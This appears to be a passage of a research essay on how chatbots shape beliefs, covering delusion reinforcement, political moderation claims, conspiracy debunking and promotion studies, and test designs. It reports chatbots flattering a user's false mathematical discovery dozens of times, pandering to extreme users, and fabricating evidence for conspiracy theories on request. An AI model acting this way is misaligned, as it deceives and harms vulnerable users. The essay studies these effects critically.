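In August 2025 the New York Times described a case that fits this pattern closely. Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe that he had found a new kind of mathematics that could break internet encryption. He asked more than 50 times whether it was real, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. He began to doubt it after he described the theory to Google's Gemini in a new conversation and Gemini said the chance that it was true was close to zero. But when the reporters gave Gemini and Claude parts of the original conversation to continue, both responded much as ChatGPT had. The difference seems to have come less from the choice of chatbot than from the earlier conversation, which gave any model evidence of what kind of partner Brooks had been talking to.

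A single case can't show how common this is. Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues (2025) ran a more systematic test on eight models, using 16 scenarios they wrote in which a simulated user develops a delusion over 12 turns. On a scale from 0 (challenges the delusion) to 2 (confirms and extends it), the average reply scored 0.91. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested seeking help. Models did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion than when the user stated it openly, as one would expect if post-training had taught them to recognise alarming statements but not the gradual build-up to them. Scores varied widely, and developers have since replaced most of the models.

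No one yet knows how often chatbots cause delusions. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. With some 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. Many of them may have been ill before they used ChatGPT, and the estimate doesn't cover how ChatGPT replied to them.

Conversation length itself appears to matter. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training can degrade in long ones. The political audits would probably not detect this, because Timoneda's scripted users pressed for an answer twice, whereas Brooks's conversation lasted three weeks.

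## Whether conversations with chatbots make people less extreme

Rathje and colleagues instructed the chatbots in their experiments to agree or disagree, but most people use chatbots without such instructions. The best-known study of ordinary chatbots is an analysis by the data journalist John Burn-Murdoch, published in the Financial Times on 28 March 2026. He concluded that all the major chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions.

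### The Financial Times analysis

Burn-Murdoch took 61 questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans, and used the answers to represent public opinion. Hvylya reports that each chatbot discussed each topic several times with users simulated by language models. Half of these users came with no information about their politics, and half had a persona that reflected the beliefs of real Americans. Burn-Murdoch matched the simulated users to chatbots using YouGov polling on which platforms partisans prefer.

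GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled users towards the centre-left by similar amounts, while Grok pulled them towards the centre-right. Most users moved slightly left or right as a result, but those who started far out on the chatbot's own side moved towards the centre. Burn-Murdoch reports that hardliners on both sides moved away from extreme beliefs, on average, even when the chatbot knew their politics.

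He also looked at conspiracy claims, such as those about rigged elections or a link between vaccines and autism. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a blog post critical of the analysis, quotes his finding that these beliefs are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population, while chatbots almost never agree with them. A chatbot that copied the mix of views on social media would presumably endorse such claims fairly often, so chatbots evidently don't copy it. They may still reproduce the rest of their training data, which contains many rebuttals of famous conspiracy theories, or post-training may have taught them to reject the claims.

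The political result is harder to interpret. After discussing the data with Burn-Murdoch online, the blog's author concluded that the scale was designed to accentuate differences between Democratic and Republican voters, and that its far-left end was roughly Barack Obama's position. If so, a person at either end may agree with one party about nearly everything, as millions of Americans do, and moving toward the center would not mean moving away from a rare view.

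### An effect built into the formula

In UnHerd (2026), James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, objects that no human users took part. He reports that Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as a weighted average of the simulated user's initial opinion and the chatbot's response:

final opinion = 0.8 × user's opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's position

On a scale where 0 is the centre, a user at 10 who talks to a chatbot at 2 ends at 8.4. The formula always makes users less extreme if they start out more extreme than the chatbot. Burn-Murdoch measured the chatbots' positions but assumed how far users would move towards them.

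| User's opinion | Chatbot's position | Weight on the chatbot | Final opinion | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 8.4 | Inward |
| 10 | 2 | 5% | 9.6 | Inward |
| 10 | 2 | 0% (user ignores it) | 10 | None |
| 10 | 2 | −5% (user reacts against it) | 10.4 | Outward |
| 0 | 2 | 20% | 0.4 | Outward |

Even a chatbot that picked its positions at random from −10 to 10 would bring a user at 10 down to 8 on average.

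*Will AI Revive the Centre?* asks why opinion remains polarised after the nudge instead of gathering in the middle, and the formula may also explain this. Under the formula, opinion can stay polarised even if a chatbot takes the same position with everyone, because every gap between users shrinks by a fifth and the distribution keeps its shape. Two camps at −8 and 8, for example, move to −6.4 and 6.4 after talking to a chatbot at 0. One explanation the blog offers is instead that chatbots are too agreeable to change people's minds much.

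The gap between users' views shrinks less when they choose chatbots that suit them. Suppose users at −6 talk to a chatbot at −2, and users at 6 talk to one at 2. They end at −5.2 and 5.2, so the gap falls from 12 to 10.4. If they had all used the same chatbot, it would have fallen to 9.6.

Burn-Murdoch justified the weight by citing a persuasion study published in *Science* in December 2025. Rosen-Birch correctly replies that the study tested chatbots instructed to persuade, so it doesn't show how far people move in ordinary conversations. His complaint that the analysis ignores sycophancy is weaker, since half of the simulated users had political personas and Burn-Murdoch reports that the moderating effect persisted when the chatbot knew a user's leanings.

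These criticisms do not undermine the measurements of the chatbots themselves, which do not depend on the 20 per cent figure. Three of the chatbots took positions somewhat left of centre, Grok took positions somewhat right of centre, and all of them rejected conspiracy claims almost every time. These results broadly agree with other researchers' political tests of chatbots.

### Pandering and moderation at the same time

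Burn-Murdoch's result and that of *AI Pandering* seem to conflict because they measure different things. *AI Pandering* measured how far chatbots moved towards their simulated users, and found that they did so in most conversations, most strongly with extreme users. Burn-Murdoch measured the distance that remained between chatbot and user. Suppose a chatbot takes position 2 with strangers but shifts to 6 for a user at 10. It has moved halfway to the user's view, which is a lot of pandering. But it is still less extreme than the user, so the formula moves the user from 10 to 9.2 and counts this as moderation.

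Pandering reduces the calculated effect, here from 1.6 points to 0.8, but cannot reverse it unless the chatbot becomes more extreme than the user. But a real user at 10 who expected an argument and got a reply at 6 might take it as support and hold the original view more firmly. Rathje and colleagues' results suggest that this could happen, which would make the weight negative in the conversations where the chatbot panders most.

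Chatbots may also accommodate returning users more than strangers. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) examined ChatGPT, which can store users' opinions and preferences between conversations. The researchers created personas without stating their politics, then asked ChatGPT about seemingly unrelated topics. Its answers differed between personas in ways that matched the views of Republican and Democratic voters. Tests that simulate first-time users would miss most of this effect.

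### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Experiments with people can measure the weight that Burn-Murdoch had to assume. In the most influential one, reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, explain their reasons, and rate their belief from 0 to 100. The treatment group then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. The researchers had given the model each person's reasons and rating and told it to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was wrong. A control group talked to the same model about a neutral topic.

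In the first of two studies, belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and in the second it fell by 12.3 points more. Belief fell by about a fifth of its initial level in both, and in the first study the researchers found no significant rebound ten days or two months later. The conversations also reduced belief, though by less, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

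These are the figures as first published. The researchers later discovered that they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and *Science* issued an expression of concern. Retraction Watch covered the notice in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data with 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190. The reduction is still about 20 per cent and still lasts two months.

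Most participants did not give up their theory. In the first study's original figures, 27 per cent of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton argues that the psychological longings behind such beliefs remain.

The Financial Times formula would also give a drop of one-fifth for a chatbot that stands at 0 on the belief scale and has a weight of 20 per cent. That weight is therefore plausible for a chatbot that has read the user's reasons and is trying as hard as it can to refute a factual claim, but a chatbot does neither in an ordinary conversation about tax or abortion.

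*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) later applied the method to some of the oldest conspiracy theories, and *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applied it to theories about current events. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the dialogues work even when people think the chatbot is human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a separate Dutch and German team (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots succeed even though people can recognise them as AI. Both results suggest that the arguments do more to change people's minds than any special trust in machines.

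### Talking people into them

If good arguments against a conspiracy theory can reduce belief, arguments for it might raise belief just as much. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies that tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model instructed either to promote or to debunk it. The first study used a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards, and the second used the ordinary version. The third used the ordinary version with an instruction to make only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used four newer models, which the researchers allowed to invent evidence.

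| Model | Change in belief when told to promote | Change in belief when told to debunk |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the researchers told the fourth new model, GPT-5.2, to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of conversations and refused in another 15.6 per cent. Participants' belief fell by 14 points. In those conversations, 3.6 per cent of GPT-5.2's claims were false, compared with 41 per cent of Claude's, 82 per cent of Grok's and 89 per cent of Gemini's.

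The ability to persuade therefore does not by itself favour the truth. In both studies of GPT-4o without the accuracy rule, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as better and more informative than the arguments against them. All four newer models must have learned from a great deal of mainstream text, yet three promoted conspiracy theories on request. GPT-5.2's resistance more likely came from its post-training than from unusually moderate training text.

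The accuracy rule worked partly because GPT-4o could distinguish true claims from false ones. Once it started listing facts, it often argued against the theory. But the rule did not remove the effect entirely, because a model can mislead with true statements if it leaves out their context. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts made people more extreme.

Some of the results are more encouraging. Debunking by GPT-4o without safeguards moved 16 per cent of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7 per cent that far. When a second chatbot corrected the false claims after the promotional conversations, belief fell below its starting level. People were also more careful in public than in private. In the fourth study, debunking cut the share who said they would publish a post supporting their theory by 24 percentage points, while promotion by any model raised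 it by at most 9.

### Chatbots that argue back

A conspiracy theory is usually false, so debunking it makes people both less extreme and better informed. With political opinions, moving towards the centre does not necessarily mean moving towards the truth. Several teams have tested whether a chatbot that disagrees with people can still bring them closer together. Some measured how extreme people's opinions were, and others measured affective polarisation, the dislike between supporters of different parties.

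*Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 American adults, which measured how extreme participants' opinions were and how they felt about people who disagreed with them. One chatbot argued firmly against a participant's most polarised view, on subjects such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. A second also argued against it but acknowledged other views and asked questions, and a third talked about something unrelated. Participants who talked to either of the first two held less extreme opinions afterwards than those who talked to the third. Only the second chatbot also made participants feel warmer towards people who disagreed with them and more willing to talk to them.

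*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) asked 527 Americans to argue either for or against their own opinion, with a chatbot or alone in an essay. Immediately afterwards, polarisation had fallen more among those who defended their own view against the chatbot than among those who argued the other side. A collaborative style of discussion narrowed the difference. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), the chatbot spoke as a Democrat or a Republican. The experiment found that polarisation fell when people heard disagreement from their own party or agreement from the other.

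*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions by arguing for the consensus among academic economists. It persuaded people less when they had reason to see it as politically biased. A chatbot that many conservatives regard as left-wing may therefore have the least influence on the people whose views would have to change most.

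All these chatbots opposed the user or took a side because researchers had told them to. The experiments show that a chatbot can moderate opinions if someone designs it to do so.

### Persuasion in any direction

Burn-Murdoch cited a much larger study for his weight on a chatbot's position, and it also tested chatbots that were asked to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra post-training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and choosing the right prompt made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than using a bigger model or tailoring arguments to the individual. If the usual weight were 20 per cent, a 51 per cent boost would raise it to about 30 per cent, so no single weight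 could describe every chatbot.

The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims for accuracy. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* explains that the most persuasive arguments were packed with facts and evidence, and that those with the most tended to contain more errors. This complicates the idea that chatbots will spread expert opinion by being persuasive, since the most persuasive chatbots may be ones that experts would correct.

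Chatbots have kept getting more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was better than elite debaters, including four world champions, at changing people's minds on social and political issues. But a chatbot's skill at arguing for an assigned position is weak evidence of which position it takes when nobody assigns one.

People can also absorb a chatbot's position without discussing it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues with a tool that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers biased the suggestions to the left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and to the right on fracking and voting rights for convicts, according to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion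 even if its bias is known*.

After writing with the tool, participants' attitudes had moved towards its position on each subject. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a short summary by a news aggregator, reports a shift of about half a point on a five-point scale, even in people who did not accept the suggested text. The same arguments had less effect when presented as static text. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not help.

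An earlier experiment in the same line of research, reported by Waldron (2023) in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, had a similar result. More than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, and those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) found that people tended to move towards a partisan chatbot's bias even when it went against their own party. For example, Republicans who talked to a liberal chatbot became less supportive of a conservative policy than those who talked to a neutral one. A biased tool can move people in whichever direction its designer chooses, and these experiments give no sign of a special pull towards the centre.

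### Chatbots left to their defaults

Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, base their reply to the Financial Times on this distinction. They accept that chatbots can reduce conspiracy beliefs, but point out that researchers had designed those chatbots to challenge people with evidence. A company that earns money by keeping users engaged has a reason to do the opposite. OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026, and within six weeks annualised advertising revenue exceeded $100 million. OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence the answers. Brady and Finkel worry that the need to hold people's attention will gradually favour flattery, as they believe it favoured outrage on social media. Their prediction rests on an analogy, and Williams, who also reasons from commercial motives, reaches the opposite conclusion.

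Far fewer experiments have tested how a chatbot's default output affects people. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to departments of ethnic studies. They read either Wikipedia's account, a default summary by GPT-4o, or a summary GPT-4o had written from a liberal or conservative perspective. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

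| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | — |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 |

The default summary had a statistically significant but small effect, equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step along the scale. It shifted readers in a liberal direction rather than towards the scale's midpoint of 3. The readers who ended closest to the midpoint had read the conservative summary.

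Shu and colleagues found no significant effect of the default summary among liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analyzed separately. The result therefore can't show whether the summary made conservatives more moderate, liberals less so, or both. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to act as a historian and teacher, but a plainer prompt led to the same liberal framing. The experiment covered only two events, both protests that the left tends to admire, although the researchers found similar framing in GPT-4o's summaries of other events.

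*Hidden Persuaders* found a shift in the same direction before the 2024 election, when 935 registered voters had five exchanges about politics with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4. The researchers did not ask the models to support anyone, yet Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Trump supporters who wavered became less partisan, while undecided voters who chose Biden became more partisan. In both studies, people moved towards the model's own left-of-centre position, as the weighted average would predict.

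Default summaries can also change what people read. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compared news articles with AI browsers' summaries of them, but did not test readers. The summaries were less politically biased than the articles overall, but the change was uneven. On immigration, 36 per cent of right-leaning articles became neutral in summary, compared with 16 per cent of left-leaning ones, and 10 per cent of neutral articles acquired a left-wing lean, while 2 per cent acquired a right-wing one. Such a tool would narrow the political range of the news a person sees on that subject and shift it to the left.

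The effect on beliefs also depends on what people would have done without a chatbot. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had 2,858 people in Britain use either a chatbot or a search engine to research topics such as immigration, climate change and vaccines. Before and after, participants rated true and false claims about these topics. The chatbots improved their knowledge about as much as the search engine did. The institute also found that 32 per cent of chatbot users in Britain used one to find information relevant to their vote in the 2024 general election. If most of them would otherwise have searched the web, the chatbots probably made little difference to the accuracy of their beliefs. The difference could have been larger for people who would otherwise have relied on social media, which is the comparison Burn-Murdoch had in mind.

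## Which tests would tell the explanations apart

Every explanation of why chatbots sound moderate predicts mainstream answers, so a researcher has to change something, such as the prompt, the temperature or the training corpus, and see how the answers change. The table shows what each explanation predicts. It lists the three branches of the post-training account separately because they predict different results.

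| Explanation | Base model's spread of views | Change after post-training | Response to a fringe prompt | Response to temperature | Effect of changing the corpus | Effect of changing the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful sampling | Wide, because the model copies the mix in the corpus | Little, because later training leaves the mix alone | Many fringe answers, because the wording suggests a fringe author | More rare answers as it rises, because each has some probability | Fringe answers rise in step with fringe text, because the model copies proportions | Some, because an instruction is a clue about who is writing |
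| Narrowing by preference training | Wide, because the narrowing comes later | Less variety but the same leading view, because common answers gain most | Little, because one assistant's voice has replaced many authors' | Small at ordinary settings, because one answer has nearly all the probability | Little until another view takes the lead, because the leader gains most | Rare views return if the user asks for a list, because the model still knows them |
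| Shift by raters or rules | Any width, but a different average, because the lean comes later | The average moves, because favoured answers gain probability | Firm on views that the raters or rules covered, because training penalised them | No return to the base model's leading view, because temperature keeps the order | The lean persists but its strength changes, because old probabilities still count | Large if the lean came from written instructions, because removing them removes it |
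| Agreement with the user | Varies with the opening, because the model copies how people reply to each other | Answers differ more between users, because raters reward agreement | Agreement if the user holds the view, because the user's opinion is the cue | Little change in direction, because the cue still favours agreement | Small, if most of the habit comes from ratings | Less agreement if told to ignore the user's opinion, because the cue loses weight |

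Changing the sampling temperature helps tell the explanations apart only if the results are compared with the base model's. Suppose that typicality bias has narrowed shares of 70, 25 and 5 per cent for views A, B and C to 88.3, 11.3 and 0.45 per cent. If one token decides the answer, a temperature of 2 restores the original shares exactly. Suppose instead that raters slightly favoured B, which rose to 71 per cent while A fell to 27. At a temperature of 2, B still leads by 56 per cent to 35, and no temperature puts A back in the lead. If the finished chatbot's leading view differs from the base model's, something other than narrowing has changed it.

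Tests should use several versions of each fringe prompt to separate the effect of the user's beliefs from the effect of the wording. The user can state the view as their own, attribute it to a neighbour, or ask a neutral question in believers' vocabulary. If the model is sycophantic, it should agree mainly when the view is the user's own. If it samples human text faithfully, it should respond to the vocabulary regardless of who holds the view.

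*Confident but Conflicted* (2026) presented four models with claims that contradict mainstream science, such as that 5G exposure causes rapid cognitive decline. Its results suggest that Llama is more susceptible than the other three to anti-establishment framing on subjects that people debate heavily online. But each model responded to claims it had generated itself, so some sets may have been more persuasive than others. Comparing the models would require giving them all the same claims.

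### Questions on which the public and experts disagree

The explanations can predict opposite answers when most people hold a misconception that most experts reject. A model that samples faithfully from popular writing should usually repeat the misconception, while a model trained for accuracy should give the experts' answer. Genetically modified food is a good test case. In 2015 the Pew Research Center reported that 88 per cent of the American scientists it surveyed thought such food was safe to eat, compared with 37 per cent of the public.

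Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had four models from OpenAI and Anthropic vote yes or no on policies about five subjects with a stable expert consensus: carbon emissions, genetically modified organisms, free trade, fluoride in drinking water and vaccination. They also included a reversed version of each policy, so that a habit of voting yes would not be mistaken for agreement with experts. By default, every model sided with the experts on all five subjects. This evidence is limited because most Americans also side with the experts on emissions, trade and vaccination, so a model that copied public opinion would have voted the same way on those three.

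Economics supplies many more questions. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly asks a panel of leading academic economists whether they agree with statements about policy. In 2013 Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales compared the panel's answers with those of a representative sample of Americans. The share who agreed with a statement differed between the two groups by 35 percentage points on average, and the gap was widest on the questions where economists agreed most with each other.

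Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, tested 15 models on 885 of these statements. The best, Gemini 3.0 Flash, chose the economists' most common answer 65 per cent of the time, and the worst, Grok 4.1, 45 per cent. Individual economists chose it 52 per cent of the time, less often than 13 of the 15 models. Counting answers one step away on the five-point scale as matches raises the models' scores to between 78 and 97 per cent, but a model that always answered "agree" would then match whenever the most common answer was "strongly agree", "agree" or "uncertain".

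The models made larger errors on statements that divided the economists. Together with Sapienza and Zingales's result, this implies that the models come closest to economists on the kind of question where the public disagrees with economists most. That is hard to explain if the models reproduce public opinion.

It fits more easily with a model that reproduces its corpus. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that models will probably give mainstream scientific answers most of the time because mainstream science dominates technical material on the internet. Economists have also written far more about trade policy than the public has. The Clark Center publishes its panel's answers online, so they may be in the models' training data.

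Statements newer than a model's training text can help tell the explanations apart, because the model can't have read the panel's answers to them. Gürdal and Torul tried this with two older models. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error jumped by 0.21 of a step on the scale for statements made just after its training text ended, as expected if it had relied on remembered answers. Claude 3 Haiku's error did not change significantly. The question remains open because the test covered only two models and their results conflict.

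The study's design also limits what it can show about sampling. The prompt told each model that it was an expert academic economist, so a model that faithfully samples human text should answer as economists do. This study and the one on policy votes both set the temperature to zero, which hides how often a model would have given a less likely answer.

Experts have no special authority on questions of value, but researchers can still compare a model's answers with public opinion. *MillStone* (2025) lists issues on which the models it tested agreed with each other. On average, 82 per cent of their answers opposed the death penalty, while just over half of Americans have supported it in recent Gallup polls. The list leaves out issues that divided the models, so it can't show how one-sided their answers are in general.

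| Topic | Models | Experts | American public | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified food | All four side with the experts | 88% consider it safe | 37% consider it safe | Fulay and colleagues |
| Carbon emissions | All four side with the experts | Consensus for cuts | Majority for cuts | Fulay and colleagues |
| Compulsory vaccination for school | 100% in favour | Broadly in favour | Majority in favour | *MillStone* |
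| Health, education and welfare economics | Agree with 72% of statements | 40% of answers are "agree" | Not measured | Gürdal and Torul |
| International economics and macroeconomics | Disagree with about 28% of statements | About half that rate | Not measured | Gürdal and Torul |
| Death penalty | 82% against | No agreed answer | Narrow majority in favour | *MillStone* |

The most useful missing data are answers from experts, the public and language models to the same questions. Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ* describes part of such a design, in which 100 members of the public responded to ten of the economists' statements. Putting the same ten to a base model and its finished version would take almost no effort. *Generics in science communication* (2026) gives laypeople, scientists and two models the same findings from psychology and biomedicine,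 but its questions are about how general, credible and important the conclusions seem, not which side of a dispute is right.

### What twenty questions can show

Suppose a researcher has 20 questions, and on each one 60 per cent of the relevant passages in the corpus repeat a misconception. A model that samples faithfully at a temperature of 1 would reject about 8 of the 20 misconceptions. A model that training has shaped towards expert opinion would reject about 19. If the model under test rejects 18, its result is closer to the second model's.

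Each rejection is 0.95/0.40, or 2.375, times as likely from the expert-shaped model. Each repetition of the misconception is 0.60/0.05, or 12, times as likely from the faithful sampler. If the questions are independent, the combined odds are

2.375¹⁸ / 12² ≈ 40,000 to 1

in favour of the expert-shaped model. Someone who had thought faithful sampling 100 times as likely beforehand should now favour the other explanation by about 400 to 1.

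This result depends heavily on the questions being independent. Several might concern the same vaccine myth, so a model that gets one right tends to get the others right. If the 20 questions carried only as much information as five independent ones, the odds would fall from 40,000 to 1 to the fourth root of that, or about 14 to 1.

Even the larger figure doesn't rule out faithful sampling from a filtered corpus. The developer may have filtered the corpus until 95 per cent of the relevant passages rejected the misconception, in which case faithful sampling would also produce a 95 per cent rejection rate. The result is equally likely under both explanations, so adding more questions of the same kind would never separate them.

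The researcher therefore has to test the base model too. It should already reject about 19 of the 20 misconceptions if the filter is responsible, but about eight if post-training is. The prompts need careful wording because they can suggest an expert author. If the corpus is open, the researcher can also count the passages.

Post-training could also move a model the other way. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) tested models on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, before and after preference training. Accuracy fell by an average of 25 per cent, mostly because of supervised fine-tuning, although the paper elsewhere calls the decrease slight. The models are now old, but the result is a reason not to assume that a chatbot's accurate answers come from post-training.

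### Crossing two corpora with two kinds of post-training

The most informative experiment would vary the corpus and the post-training separately. A researcher would build two corpora of the same size and on the same subjects, one with fringe views in 1 per cent of the relevant passages and the other with 10 per cent. After pretraining a model on each corpus, the researcher would make two copies of each model, giving one copy post-training that avoids contested subjects and the other post-training that penalises the fringe view. The researcher would score the two base models and the four post-trained models for their average view, the spread of their views and their response to fringe prompts, and repeat the training with different random seeds.

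Suppose the second kind of post-training divides the odds of a fringe answer by 20. The rates of fringe answers to a neutral question would then be:

| Model | Corpus with 1% fringe text | Corpus with 10% fringe text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 10% |
| After post-training that avoids the subject | 1% | 10% |
| After post-training that penalises the view | 0.05% | 0.55% |

If the sampling account were right, the last row would match the first. In this example both the corpus and the penalty affect the rate of fringe answers, and the choice of measure could hide either effect. In percentage points, the corpus hardly matters after the penalty, because both rates are below 1 per cent. As a ratio, it matters as much as before, since fringe answers are still about 11 times as common with the second corpus. Measuring rates this low also requires large samples. The researcher would need about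 6,000 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one fringe answer at a rate of 0.05 per cent.

OLMo 3 is the best existing model for this purpose because the Allen Institute has released its corpus, intermediate versions and post-training data. Other open models are less convenient. Ceron and colleagues note that Pythia has no version trained to follow instructions, and that Falcon 2's was trained partly on examples with images. SmolLM3 and Marin 8B each share seven datasets with OLMo 3. The existing corpora are so similar politically that the researcher would have to build the second one deliberately, as the makers of Talkie did.

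The closest published work measures toxicity (abusive or hateful language), not opinions. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus a 0 to 25 per cent share of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. They then tried to make the models less toxic with an instruction to be respectful, supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes. An automatic tool scored the toxicity of their output from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. Toxigen contains benign and hateful statements about social groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts contains sentence openings designed to draw out toxic text.

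| Treatment | Toxigen, no 4chan text | Toxigen, 10% 4chan text | Real Toxicity Prompts, no 4chan text | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

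As the sampling account predicts, base models trained on more toxic text were more toxic. After every treatment, however, the model trained on 4chan was less toxic than the one that wasn't. The formula for preference training predicts the opposite. If the reward treats two models alike, the one that starts with more toxic answers should also end with more. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on plenty of toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly from other concepts, so later training can suppress it more precisely. Simple classifiers detected toxicity more easily in the 4chan model's internal activity, which supports this explanation. However, toxicity after DPO began to rise again when the 4chan share reached 20 per cent.

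If the same were true of fringe opinions, removing them from the corpus might make a finished chatbot slightly worse at avoiding them. That is far from certain, because toxic text and fringe opinion are different things. A courteous essay on a secret world government is not toxic, and an abusive post may defend an ordinary opinion. The models were also small, with about a billion parameters. But each pretraining run took less than 12 hours on 16 processors, so a university laboratory could run a version of the experiment that scores opinions.

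*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested every combination of base model and fine-tuning data, but for cognitive biases such as the framing effect, in which describing a treatment by its survival rate rather than its death rate changes the choice. The study fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of example dialogues and instructions, with three random seeds per combination, and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a scale from 0 for no grouping to 1 for perfect grouping, sorting the models by base scored 0.10 and sorting them by fine-tuning data scored 0.03. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

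This favours pretraining as the main source of the biases, but both scores are low, so most of the variation followed neither. OLMo and T5 differ in size, internal design and corpora, and any of these differences could have produced the resemblance. The experiment included no preference training, and neither collection of examples aimed to change the biases.

On political views, the best evidence about one half of the crossed design comes from *Value Drifts* (2025), which varied the post-training and kept the base model the same. The model's stance on immigration differed depending on whether it was fine-tuned on WildChat conversations or on Alpaca, a set of example instructions and answers. Three methods of preference training, including DPO, then changed the stances very little. This suggests that the example dialogues may matter more than preference training. However, the preference data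 came from a general-purpose collection, and data in which raters consistently favoured one side could have had a larger effect.

A test can also vary the written rules used to train a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compared a model trained on principles that members of the public had helped write with one trained on a standard set. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the first model explained that such theories rest on misinterpretation and cherry-picked facts. The second replied that it had no view on controversial claims like that one.

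### Confounds

The moon-landing replies show how a test can count refusals as moderation. A researcher who counted only endorsements of the hoax would give both models a perfect score, although one of them treated a settled fact as an open controversy. *TruthfulQA* (2021) has the same weakness because it counts non-committal answers as truthful, so a model that replied "I have no comment" to all 817 questions would get a perfect truthfulness score. *HalluLens* (2025), a later set of tests for false statements, points out that *TruthfulQA* also measures how informative the answers are for this reason. Researchers studying fringe views should similarly report refusals, balanced answers and rejections separately.

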